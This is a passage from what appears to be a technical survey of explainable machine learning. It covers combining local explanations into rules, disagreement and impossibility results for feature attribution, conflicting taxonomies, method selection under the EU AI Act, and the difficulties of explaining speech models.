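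The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps, so this result mainly confirmed that SpRAy could recover a known fault. A better test came from a deep network trained on similar photographs. People had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by their padding, which was mostly plain blue sky added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

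The two tag groups differed only in whether the photograph was portrait or landscape. SpRAy separated them because it compares where relevance lies and ignores what the image shows there. A tag that appeared in a different position every time would probably be harder to find. Shrinking the relevance maps also removes small details, and someone still has to work out what each group has in common.

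### Merging local rules

If the local explanations are rules, software can combine them into a smaller set that covers the whole model. Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed deriving a rule for each training example, then repeatedly merging similar rules into more general ones. They assume that similar cases have similar explanations. They also assume that decision boundaries are simple near most examples, since a model with complicated boundaries around every example has probably overfitted its data.

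*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes its method as merging similar local explanations hierarchically. Suppose one rule refuses a loan if income is below $20,000 and debt is above $5,000, and another refuses it if income is below $25,000 and debt is above $8,000. A merged rule might refuse anyone with income below $25,000 and debt above $5,000. It would then also refuse an applicant with an income of $24,000 and a debt of $6,000, to whom neither original rule applied. Merging discards the exact boundaries of the local rules, and the merged rules have to be checked against the model again. Setzu and colleagues report that their small rule sets imitated several models accurately, about as well as the best methods that build global explanations directly.

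Rules can represent the product exactly, which averages cannot. Four rules are enough, such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1". But a product of ten such variables needs 1,024 rules, and none can be shortened because changing any one variable flips the output.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines local explanations differently, by finding sets of features that are often important together and building rules from them. It works with any local explainer that indicates which features matter. It can also choose among several, which is useful because different explainers often give different answers for the same prediction. The method found suitable rules for nearly all of 700 black-box models across 14 tabular datasets.

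### How much explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about disagreement between explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. When comparing results, they cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the numerical scores, because the methods use different scales.

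The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also have in the same position. For the lists "income, debt, age" and "income, age, postcode", feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Two more measures also require the signs to match. The last two compare how the lists order a set of features chosen by the user, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

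They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. They used enough samples for each method's results to stabilize, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement between methods.

- **COMPAS, seven features.** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other.
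- **German credit, 20 features.** Disagreement was generally stronger than on COMPAS.
- **News articles.** Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large image regions. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, it was 0.001.

Feature agreement looked better than most other measures on COMPAS, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

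In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and plausibility is no guide to faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

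### No method is best in every neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue that much of the disagreement between explanation methods is to be expected. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the black box f near an input x₀, but use different definitions of "near".

| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
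|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small random noise | The slopes of f |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | The slopes of f |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data | Adds random noise | The outputs of f |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | The slopes of f |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a number just below 1 | The slopes of f |
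| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Switches parts off, with different weights for different masks | The outputs of f |

Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation do not fit this scheme.

Methods can disagree even if the model is linear. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while gradient × input is (3, 5), which ranks x₂ first. Both are correct, but the gradient gives the effect of changing a feature by one unit, and gradient × input gives the effect of setting it to zero. This difference accounts for the two groups of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues found.

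The paper's "no free lunch" theorem concerns models that are not so simple. Let G be the set of interpretable models under consideration, such as all linear ones, and let ℓ be a loss that averages zero over a neighbourhood only if f and g agree throughout it. Define the distance from f to G as the worst loss, over all inputs, of the best model in G:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

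By the theorem, if an explanation g* from G has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, there is always another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches at least d(f, G). This follows because every model in G has a worst loss of at least d(f, G), so g* must have at least that loss at some input, and the second neighbourhood only has to contain that input.

For the product on its four points, with absolute error as the loss and all linear functions as G, the distance is 1. The constant 0, which is also the flat line of the partial dependence plot, achieves this distance and is wrong by 1 at every point. The approximation from (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ − 1, is exact at three of the four points and wrong by 4 at the last. It is better for someone who cares about those three points, while the constant is better for someone who needs to limit the worst error.

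If f belongs to G, the distance is zero, so the theorem rules out nothing and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem also allows an explanation to be excellent in the neighbourhood a user cares about, since the neighbourhood where it does badly may be far away. Han and colleagues conclude that people should choose the neighbourhood first and let that determine the method.

The choice also affects evaluation. For a network that predicts life expectancy, the researchers changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when those features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added to them. A benchmark that uses only one kind of change therefore favours the methods based on that change.

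*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods give more similar results, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This may confuse users less, but agreement between explanations doesn't make them faithful to the model.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that a failure occurs somewhere, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can fail at the input they are explaining.

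Their theorem concerns questions such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise the score. Fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ. Let g⁰ and g¹ be two ways in which the output might depend on feature j while it stays within δ of its present value, for example rising and falling. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of the two the model follows. The theorem has four conditions:

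- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear in the following sense: if f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- Feature j can vary over an interval that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has some probability in the part of that interval more than δ away.
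- For both g⁰ and g¹, the class of possible models contains every function that follows it whenever feature j is within δ, whatever the other features are, and that consists of at most two linear pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition if g⁰ and g¹ are themselves made of linear pieces. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that follow g¹, that the user's test answers "g¹". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that follow g⁰, that it answers "g⁰". Then, for any test based on the attribution alone,

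specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin that ignores the model achieves equality. If a test has a sensitivity of 90%, its specificity is at most 10%.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.1. Model P returns t for every input t. Model Q rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1.1 at t = 0.9, and then follows 2 − t. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises P's output and lowers Q's. Conversely, if P is changed far from the input so that it returns 1 at the baseline, the attribution becomes 0 even though P behaves the same near the input. If the models have other features that they ignore, linearity reduces the problem to this one.

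A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising a feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall result.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. If the model is known to be linear, attributions show how it behaves. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient can show with certainty whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. Users can also query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and users want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, five random queries detect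 this sensitivity at least 92% of the time and never produce a false positive. But for ten features at once, the researchers estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over all possible models, so attributions might still work well on typical ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that if the average of xⁿ on the baseline lies between ½ and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

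They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image result is less relevant to ordinary use, because each question concerned a single pixel, and people usually look at heatmaps to find regions.

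*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a list of weights shouldn't be expected to capture a very complicated function. It proves that attributions also fail for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups instead, though someone still has to find the right groups. For the product x₁x₂, giving the pair a score of x₁x₂ describes the function exactly, whereas splitting that score equally between the variables hides that neither does anything without the other.

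*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how much an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. Common local explanations do this only if the user can already assume that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple models have useful local explanations at every input. If so, anyone who relies on local explanations of a complex model needs separate evidence that it behaves simply near the inputs being explained, which they can get by testing it on altered inputs.

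## Competing taxonomies and methods that fit several categories

Surveys sort explanation methods in different ways and sometimes give the same method contradictory labels.

### What the surveys sort by

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, began with the problem that a user wants to solve, and distinguished four:

- **Model explanation:** find a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs.
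- **Outcome explanation:** give the reasons for one prediction.
- **Inspection:** show how the black box behaves, for example with a partial dependence plot, without building a readable substitute.
- **Transparent design:** learn a readable model directly from the data, so that there is no black box to explain.

Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues grouped methods by the form of the explanation, such as a tree or a set of rules, and noted which models and data each method works on. Model explanation, outcome explanation and transparent design correspond to the global, local and ante-hoc categories. Inspection fits less neatly, because a partial dependence plot is as global as a surrogate tree and differs from it mainly in that nobody can use the plot to predict new cases. So even this early scheme mixed the scope of an explanation with its form. It did not cover speech, because they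 knew of no work on explaining models for anything except images, text and tables.

Schwalbe and Finzel regard a 2020 review by Arrieta and colleagues as a foundation for current work. According to Speith, that review separates readable models from post-hoc methods, then model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones. At the lowest level, it sorts methods mainly into explanations by simplification, feature relevance explanations, visual explanations and local explanations.

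Three researchers who worked on the 2018 survey also co-wrote the later survey by Bodria and colleagues, which groups methods first by type of data. Bodria and colleagues reason that users first know what kind of data they have, then decide what kind of explanation they want, and only then compare methods. For instance, saliency maps and concept attribution appear under images, while highlighted words and attention scores appear under text. Prototypes and counterfactuals appear under both. The version published in 2023 also covers time series and graphs.

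Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the existing schemes. They reviewed more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021 and found that most taxonomies were shallow, limited to a subfield, or little more than an outline of the survey's chapters. Each of the more detailed ones had aspects that the others lacked. Their own taxonomy covers what someone wants to explain, what produces the explanation, and how to measure its quality. In their view, scope and access to the model's internals are only a small part of what matters in practice.

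### Speith's four approaches

Speith examined how a smaller sample of eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 built their categories. He found four approaches and suggested what kind of reader each suits.

| Approach | Typical categories | Papers | Suggested reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| By functioning, or how a method gets information from the model | Perturbing inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | 1 | Someone developing new methods |
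| By result, or what the user receives | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | 1 | Someone choosing a method for an application |
| By conceptual dimension, with several properties side by side | Stage, scope, applicability, output format | 5 | Someone who wants an overview of the whole field, perhaps for work across disciplines |
| Mixed | Stage and applicability, then simplification, feature relevance, visual and local explanations | 4 | A newcomer |

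Most of these recommendations make sense, because someone building an application usually knows what kind of explanation its users can handle. Feature scores, for example, are quick to read, whereas a surrogate model is more useful to people who know how to probe one.

Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they combine the most important distinctions and describe many methods, but later warns that such taxonomies need caution and that parts of them are "highly misleading". Schwalbe and Finzel recommend Arrieta's review, which uses a mixed taxonomy, to practitioners and researchers rather than beginners. That seems safer, because newcomers are the least able to notice the misleading parts.

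### Which conflicts are errors

Speith also compared the labels that five of the papers give to well-known methods. These are some of the conflicts he found:

| Method | Labels in different papers |
|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model; explanation by simplification; feature importance |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation; example-based explanation |
| TCAV | Concept model; meta-explanation (an explanation built from other explanations) |
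| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based; local perturbation |
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation-based; use of the model's structure |

The conflict over how to classify LIME is mostly about names. LIME is a "simplification" method because it fits a surrogate model, although the term sounds like a change to the original model. It is also a "feature importance" method because the surrogate's coefficients serve as feature scores. A paper is wrong only if it implies that a method can have just one of these labels, as the usual tree diagram tends to do.

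The labels for counterfactuals and TCAV are compatible too. A counterfactual is an example that explains one prediction. TCAV measures the effect of a concept by counting the results for many individual images.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are harder to classify. McDermid and colleagues call Integrated Gradients gradient-based and DeepLIFT perturbation-based. Samek and Müller place Integrated Gradients with perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with methods that use the model's structure. Both methods compare the input with a baseline and normally use the network's internals, so either label could apply to either method.

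The labels in each taxonomy could still follow a consistent rule. McDermid's division would be justified because Integrated Gradients uses true derivatives, while DeepLIFT uses ratios of differences. Samek and Müller's would be justified because Integrated Gradients evaluates the network at many altered inputs and depends only on the function the network computes, while DeepLIFT depends on how the layers are built. However, Speith gives gradients as a popular way of using a model's structure, which would put Integrated Gradients among the structure-based methods as well.

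The choice of rule matters to an outside auditor. DeepLIFT cannot work from inputs and outputs alone, as LIME does, but someone who reads that it is perturbation-based may expect it to. An auditor could approximate Integrated Gradients from inputs and outputs by changing one pixel slightly to estimate each derivative, though this would take about 500,000 queries for a greyscale 100 × 100 image and 50 points along the path. Samek and Müller's labels are therefore less likely to mislead an auditor, even if few would want to run that many queries.

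Other conflicts are errors. Two of the mixed taxonomies, by Angelov and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis, do not allow model-specific methods to be local or visual, but a gradient map of one photograph is model-specific, local and visual. Speith finds no basis for the exclusion and notes that Arrieta's review contains examples that contradict it. The mistake is easy to make in a scheme that puts "local", "visual" and "feature relevance" on the same level, because these terms describe an explanation's scope, format and content, respectively. LIME's highlighted picture of a dog, for example, fits all four of the lowest categories.

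There are also contradictions within a single survey. The 2021 preprint by Bodria and colleagues lists LRP as model-agnostic in one table and as model-specific in another. LRP is model-specific, because it needs the network's weights and activations. The preprint also lists RISE as model-specific, although RISE needs only the model's scores for randomly masked images. Perhaps the preprint sometimes labels methods by the models they were designed for instead of the models they can work on, but that would not explain the two labels for LRP.

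### Three proposed remedies

Speith's main proposal is to keep stage, scope and applicability and add separate dimensions for functioning, result and output format. A method can have several values in one dimension. Under this scheme, LIME is a post-hoc, local, model-agnostic method that perturbs inputs and returns both a surrogate and feature scores. This resolves the disagreement about LIME and means nobody has to choose between "local" and "feature relevance".

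It helps less with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Giving both methods both labels would end the conflict but hide the difference between them. The new scheme also contains a questionable label. Speith puts counterfactuals under feature relevance, together with TCAV, but a counterfactual is an altered input and does not score any feature.

He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. The first question in the tree might be whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. Different fields could have different trees, because some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, with more than 30 properties per method, are a step towards the database. Bodria and colleagues come close to it with the website that accompanies their survey, where they add new methods as these appear. A single entry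 for each method would make it harder to list LRP in two incompatible ways, although the labels could still be wrong.

Sarpong and Commey replace broad labels with five mathematical choices:

- **Value function:** what does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- **Reference:** with what does the method compare the input?
- **Path:** by what route does it get from the reference to the input?
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as nearby?
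- **Conservation rule:** what quantity does the method pass back through the network?

Classifying methods by what they require works well for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are hard to categorize. Both require a reference, but Integrated Gradients also requires a path, and DeepLIFT a conservation rule. This distinguishes them without requiring a decision about which is a perturbation method.

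The survey argues that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and offers a ten-item checklist so that researchers report their assumptions along with their heatmaps. The checklist would also help readers compare two studies that use the same method, because "we used SHAP" does not specify the value function. The scheme's weakness is that it covers only methods that divide one prediction among the input features, so it cannot help someone decide between an attribution and a counterfactual, or between a local explanation and a global one.

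*GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, 2026) proposes recording how an explanation is produced. It divides the work into five roles: interpreting the data, reading the model's internals, recording its outputs, running further analysis, and selecting and presenting the findings. For each claim, it records the source, the operation that produced the claim, any earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

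For LIME, dividing the input into readable parts counts as interpreting the data, fitting the surrogate counts as further analysis, and no step counts as reading the internals. SHAP's record must also state which background data supplied the values of absent features. When someone uses SHAP to guide a search for counterfactuals, further analysis appears twice, whereas an ordinary taxonomy would list the method under either "attribution" or "counterfactual", or under both without showing their order.

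The records can distinguish explanations that look identical. Suppose a bank shows an applicant the rule "refuse if income is below $20,000". If the bank's model is a list of rules, this rule is part of the model. If the rule came from a surrogate tree, it is the result of a further analysis and may not match the model's reasoning. The records can also include problems that are missing from a correct label. For example, "local, post-hoc" accurately describes SHAP values for a network's hidden features, but does not indicate that nobody has established what those features mean to the user.

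Zhong describes his framework more thoroughly than he tests it. He compared it with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and one other scheme on three methods he chose himself, did all the classification himself and ran no user study, so it is unclear whether two people would produce the same record for the same explanation. For attributions, Sarpong and Commey's scheme looks more useful at present because its five questions have definite answers, but Zhong's also covers rules, counterfactuals and concepts.

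### Choosing a method under the AI Act

Better labels would be most useful if they helped people choose a method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to choose methods for three sets of duties in the European Union's AI Act. They started with more than 100 methods covered by 30 recent surveys and kept only those mentioned at least ten times. Their final comparison has ten methods. It leaves out readable models that make the predictions themselves, and any method that needs access to a network's internals.

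They then proceeded as follows:

1. Score each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties: no false positives (it names only features that matter), no false negatives (it misses none that do), completeness, stability, resistance to manipulation, sparsity and level of detail. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers reviewed them against the literature and changed every one.
2. Decide which properties each part of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.
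3. Exclude methods with the wrong scope or stage.
4. Divide the scores by 5, take weighted averages within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and average the groups that the law requires.

Anchors, for example, scores 4 and 3 on the two faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, which average 3.5 out of 5, or 0.70. It scores 1 for stability, at full weight, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, at half weight, so its robustness is (1 + 1.5)/1.5 = 1.67 out of 5, or 0.33. Its sparsity score is the maximum, 1.00. The average of the three group scores is 0.68.

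| Part of the Act | Purpose of the explanation | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | To tell an affected person about a decision | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14 | To help the system's users interpret and oversee it | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | To document the system as a whole | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence 0.70 |

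RuleSHAP builds a set of rules using SHAP values. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and adding simpler rules or trees for readers who need them. They stress that a high score does not prove compliance, and leave tests on real systems for later.

The two-decimal scores make the ranking look firmer than it is. By the same formula, two counterfactual-style methods, CEM and DiCE, tie with RuleSHAP for third place under Article 86. The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the order of the methods did not change, but this did not test the 1–5 scores, which are more subjective. If SHAP's stability score were 3 instead of 4, RuleSHAP would overtake it for technical documentation, by 0.73 to 0.72.

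Some of SHAP's scores are also generous. It gets 5 for both false positives and false negatives, but this assumes exact Shapley values, and estimates such as KernelSHAP's can be less faithful. It gets 4 for resistance to manipulation, although Slack and colleagues disguised biased models so that SHAP failed to reveal the bias in most cases. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the comparison, and SHAP was less vulnerable to that attack than LIME.

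The taxonomic categories are first used at step 3. They exclude partial dependence plots from Article 86, because an average over all applicants doesn't explain why the bank refused one of them a loan. LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE are excluded from technical documentation because they explain single predictions. "Stage" has an unusual meaning here. It refers to whether an explanation needs a particular prediction to work on, so partial dependence counts as "ex-ante" even though it is ordinarily considered a post-hoc method.

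These exclusions are sensible, but they do not affect the three highest overall scores. Without step 3, partial dependence would score 0.58 under Article 86, and CEM, the highest-scoring method excluded from technical documentation, would score 0.63. Neither would reach the top three. So the categories help rule out methods unsuited to the question, but the choice among the rest depends on properties such as stability and faithfulness, which cannot be inferred from a method's scope and stage.

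A method that fits several categories can gain an unfair advantage from the overlap. SHAP counts as both local and global, so it passes every filter with the same seven scores. But its top marks for faithfulness apply to exact values for one prediction. A global average of those values loses much of the information in them, so it needs a separate score.

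## Why speech is a difficult input to explain

Most explanation methods score parts of an input that people recognise, such as an income, a word or a patch of fur. A recording doesn't come divided into such parts, so someone has to choose them. The choice affects what an explanation can show and how many queries to the model it needs.

### What speech contains

Phonemes are the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Pot" and "top", for example, have the same three phonemes in a different order. Speakers produce phonemes quickly. A recording of "she just had a baby" in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) has 13 speech sounds in 1.06 seconds, or about 80 milliseconds each on average.

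In vowels and some consonants, such as [b] and [z], the vocal folds in the throat vibrate. Listeners perceive the rate of vibration as pitch. A voice at 115 Hz (115 vibrations a second) also produces weaker waves, called harmonics, at 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on. The mouth and throat amplify some frequency bands, called formants, more than others, depending on the position of the tongue and lips. The lowest two formants largely determine which vowel people hear. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, they lie at 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel in "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817 Hz for "moo". "Tea" and "moo" therefore differ mainly in the second formant. The values vary between speakers.

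Paralinguistic cues, such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate, concern how someone speaks rather than which words they use. They can show that a speaker is angry or surprised, and some also affect meaning. *Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) compares "You got the joke right" with "You got the joke, right?", which differ only in pauses and intonation.

### Waveforms, spectrograms and MFCCs

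A waveform stores air pressure, usually as 16,000 samples a second for microphone recordings. On a plot of the samples, people can recognise a vowel by its regular peaks, [sh] by its irregular noise, and [b] by a near-silence followed by a small burst. They can also calculate the pitch from how often the wave repeats (10 times in 38.75 milliseconds is 258 Hz), but they can rarely tell one vowel from another.

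A spectrogram makes this easier because it shows the energy at each frequency. Software produces the usual kind, the log-mel spectrogram, in four steps:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. Calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
3. Add up the energy within 80 or 128 frequency bands.
4. Take the logarithm of each total.

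The bands follow the mel scale, m = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700), on which equal steps sound like equal changes in pitch. The range from 100 to 200 Hz spans 133 mels, but the range from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz spans only 24, so the bands are narrower at low frequencies.

Formants appear on a spectrogram as dark horizontal bars, which trained people can read fairly well. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988) tested five trained readers, who identified consonants like [b] and [t] correctly in 73–82% of cases, depending on the context. Listeners identified the same sounds correctly in 85–97% of cases. *Seeing isn't Hearing* (Loakman, James and Lin, 2025) tested one trained phonetician, a co-author, on 100 images that each combined a spectrogram with a waveform. The phonetician picked the right word out of four for 75 of them. Loakman and colleagues expect untrained people to do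 no better than chance, although they didn't test any. A heatmap drawn on a spectrogram may therefore help a phonetician but not the owner of a voice assistant.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress each frame further. They describe its log spectrum as a sum of slow and fast ripples and record the strength of each. Keeping only the 12 slowest preserves the spectrum's overall shape, which identifies the phoneme, but discards the pitch along with the fine ripples that come from the harmonics. Adding the frame's energy gives 13 numbers, and including each number's rate of change and acceleration over time brings the total to 39.

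MFCCs are the hardest of the three to interpret. Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC* calls them "an abstract domain" and explains that information about the formants is spread over several coefficients, so if an explanation gives coefficient 7 a high score, a reader can't match that score to a particular sound.

### 32,000 samples or five words

Suppose a voice assistant receives the two-second spoken command "turn on the kitchen lights". The table shows how many features the command has in each form.

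| Features | Number | Queries for occlusion | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples | 32,000 | 32,001 | 2³²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 9,633 digits |
| Spectrogram cells (80 bands × 200 frames) | 16,000 | 16,001 | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, with 4,817 digits |
| MFCCs (39 × 200 frames) | 7,800 | 7,801 | 2⁷⁸⁰⁰, with 2,349 digits |
| Words | 5 | 6 | 32 |

If the features are the words of a five-word utterance, 32 queries are enough to compute exact Shapley values, but if they are audio samples or spectrogram cells, a computer can try only a negligible fraction of the possible masks.

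Taking more random masks would not solve the problem. An 80-millisecond phoneme covers about 640 spectrogram cells. If each mask removes every cell with probability one half, practically all masks will leave between 270 and 370 of them in place. The model never receives the command without that phoneme, so the method cannot measure what the phoneme contributes. Removing cells one at a time doesn't help either, because one cell in 16,000 barely affects the output. Shen and colleagues think such small, noisy effects are probably why attributions for fine-grained speech features are unreliable.

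Words avoid these problems, but using them requires a transcript and forced alignment, which automatically matches each word to the time at which the speaker said it. Words are also of little use if the question is about the speaker's emotion or identity, since the evidence may be spread across the whole recording.

### When one cue can replace another

Speech conveys the same information in several ways at once. According to *Tailored Perception*, as many as 16 acoustic cues distinguish "rapid" from "rabid". When experimenters weaken one cue, another can compensate, so listeners still hear the same phoneme. *Experience with speech sounds is not necessary for cue trading by budgerigars* describes this effect, called cue trading.

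This redundancy helps listeners in noisy rooms, but it can make the results of methods that remove one feature at a time misleading. Suppose a model returns 1 if it finds at least one of two cues and 0 otherwise. When both cues are present, occlusion gives each a score of 0, as it does with redundant words in a spam filter, whereas Shapley values give each 0.5. The zeros are correct in that neither cue is necessary, but a reader could easily conclude that the model uses neither.

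The problem grows with the number of cues. If any one of 16 cues were enough, each would have a Shapley value of 1/16. A random mask that removes each cue with a probability of one half would remove all 16 once in 65,536 tries on average. A LIME run with 5,000 masks would have a 93% chance of producing no change in the output, in which case LIME would give every cue a weight of zero.

Real speech cues differ in strength. *How Listeners Weight Acoustic Cues to Intonational Phrase Boundaries* reports that people detected 84% of the boundaries between spoken phrases when all cues were present and 81% with only the pause. They detected 57% with only the change in pitch and 58% with only the lengthened final syllable.

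These results concern listeners, and a model may depend on a single cue even if the signal has many. An occlusion score of zero can mean either that the model ignores the cue or that another cue can replace it. Removing cues in pairs would distinguish these cases if there is only one such replacement, but 16,000 cells form about 128 million pairs, compared with ten for five words.

### Silence as a baseline

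The strongest cue in that experiment was a pause, so silence can itself be evidence. This complicates its use as a baseline for speech, which seems natural and which Shen and colleagues adopt. Because [b] begins with near-silence, silencing 50 milliseconds of a vowel may add evidence for a consonant as well as remove evidence for the vowel.

The clearest case comes from deepfake detection, where *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of genuine and synthetic speech. The genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, because developers usually design speech synthesisers to leave them out. Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence. Its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where it misclassifies genuine and fake recordings equally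 often, was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested a larger network trained on recordings with the silence left in. When they trimmed the silence from the test recordings, its error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

The shortcut also affects newer models. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech network whose weights they left unchanged. Trimming silence from the same-dataset test recordings, but not from the training recordings, raised the error by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

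A silent baseline can give misleading attributions for a detector that treats a longer opening silence as a sign of genuine speech. Replacing the first word of a genuine recording with silence lengthens the opening silence, so the recording looks more genuine to the detector. The method may then score the word as evidence against "genuine", regardless of how it sounded. The replacement may also look artificial if it consists of exact zeros, because silence in a real recording contains faint noise from the room and the microphone.

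Zeros can even change how a network represents the speech around them. Elabid and Arar padded recordings with zeros to a fixed length and found that the features of the original speech at layer 4 differed by 31% on average with and without the padding. WavLM's first layer rescales its values by their mean and variance over the whole recording, including the zeros. Elabid and Arar tested padding rather than masking, but zeros in the middle of a recording also affect that mean and variance. Some of the change in score after masking a word could therefore come from changes in how the network represents the unmasked words.

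### What to put in a masked region

The meaning of a zero depends on the representation. In a waveform, it means silence. In a log spectrogram, it is the logarithm of 1, so replacing the value of a quiet cell with an energy of 0.001 (a logarithm of −6.9) with zero makes that cell's energy a thousand times greater. Many systems also rescale the spectrogram so that its average is zero. In *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024), a zero therefore stands for the average energy of the recording. The researchers chose this value partly because their models were trained with the same kind of masking.

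In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) tested how much explanations depend on the values that replace hidden segments of the input. Their model detects singing in music excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. They used SoundLIME, a version of LIME that divides a spectrogram into segments, here ten segments of time or ten of frequency. Each explanation consisted of the three most influential segments. They tried five replacements: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and random noise.

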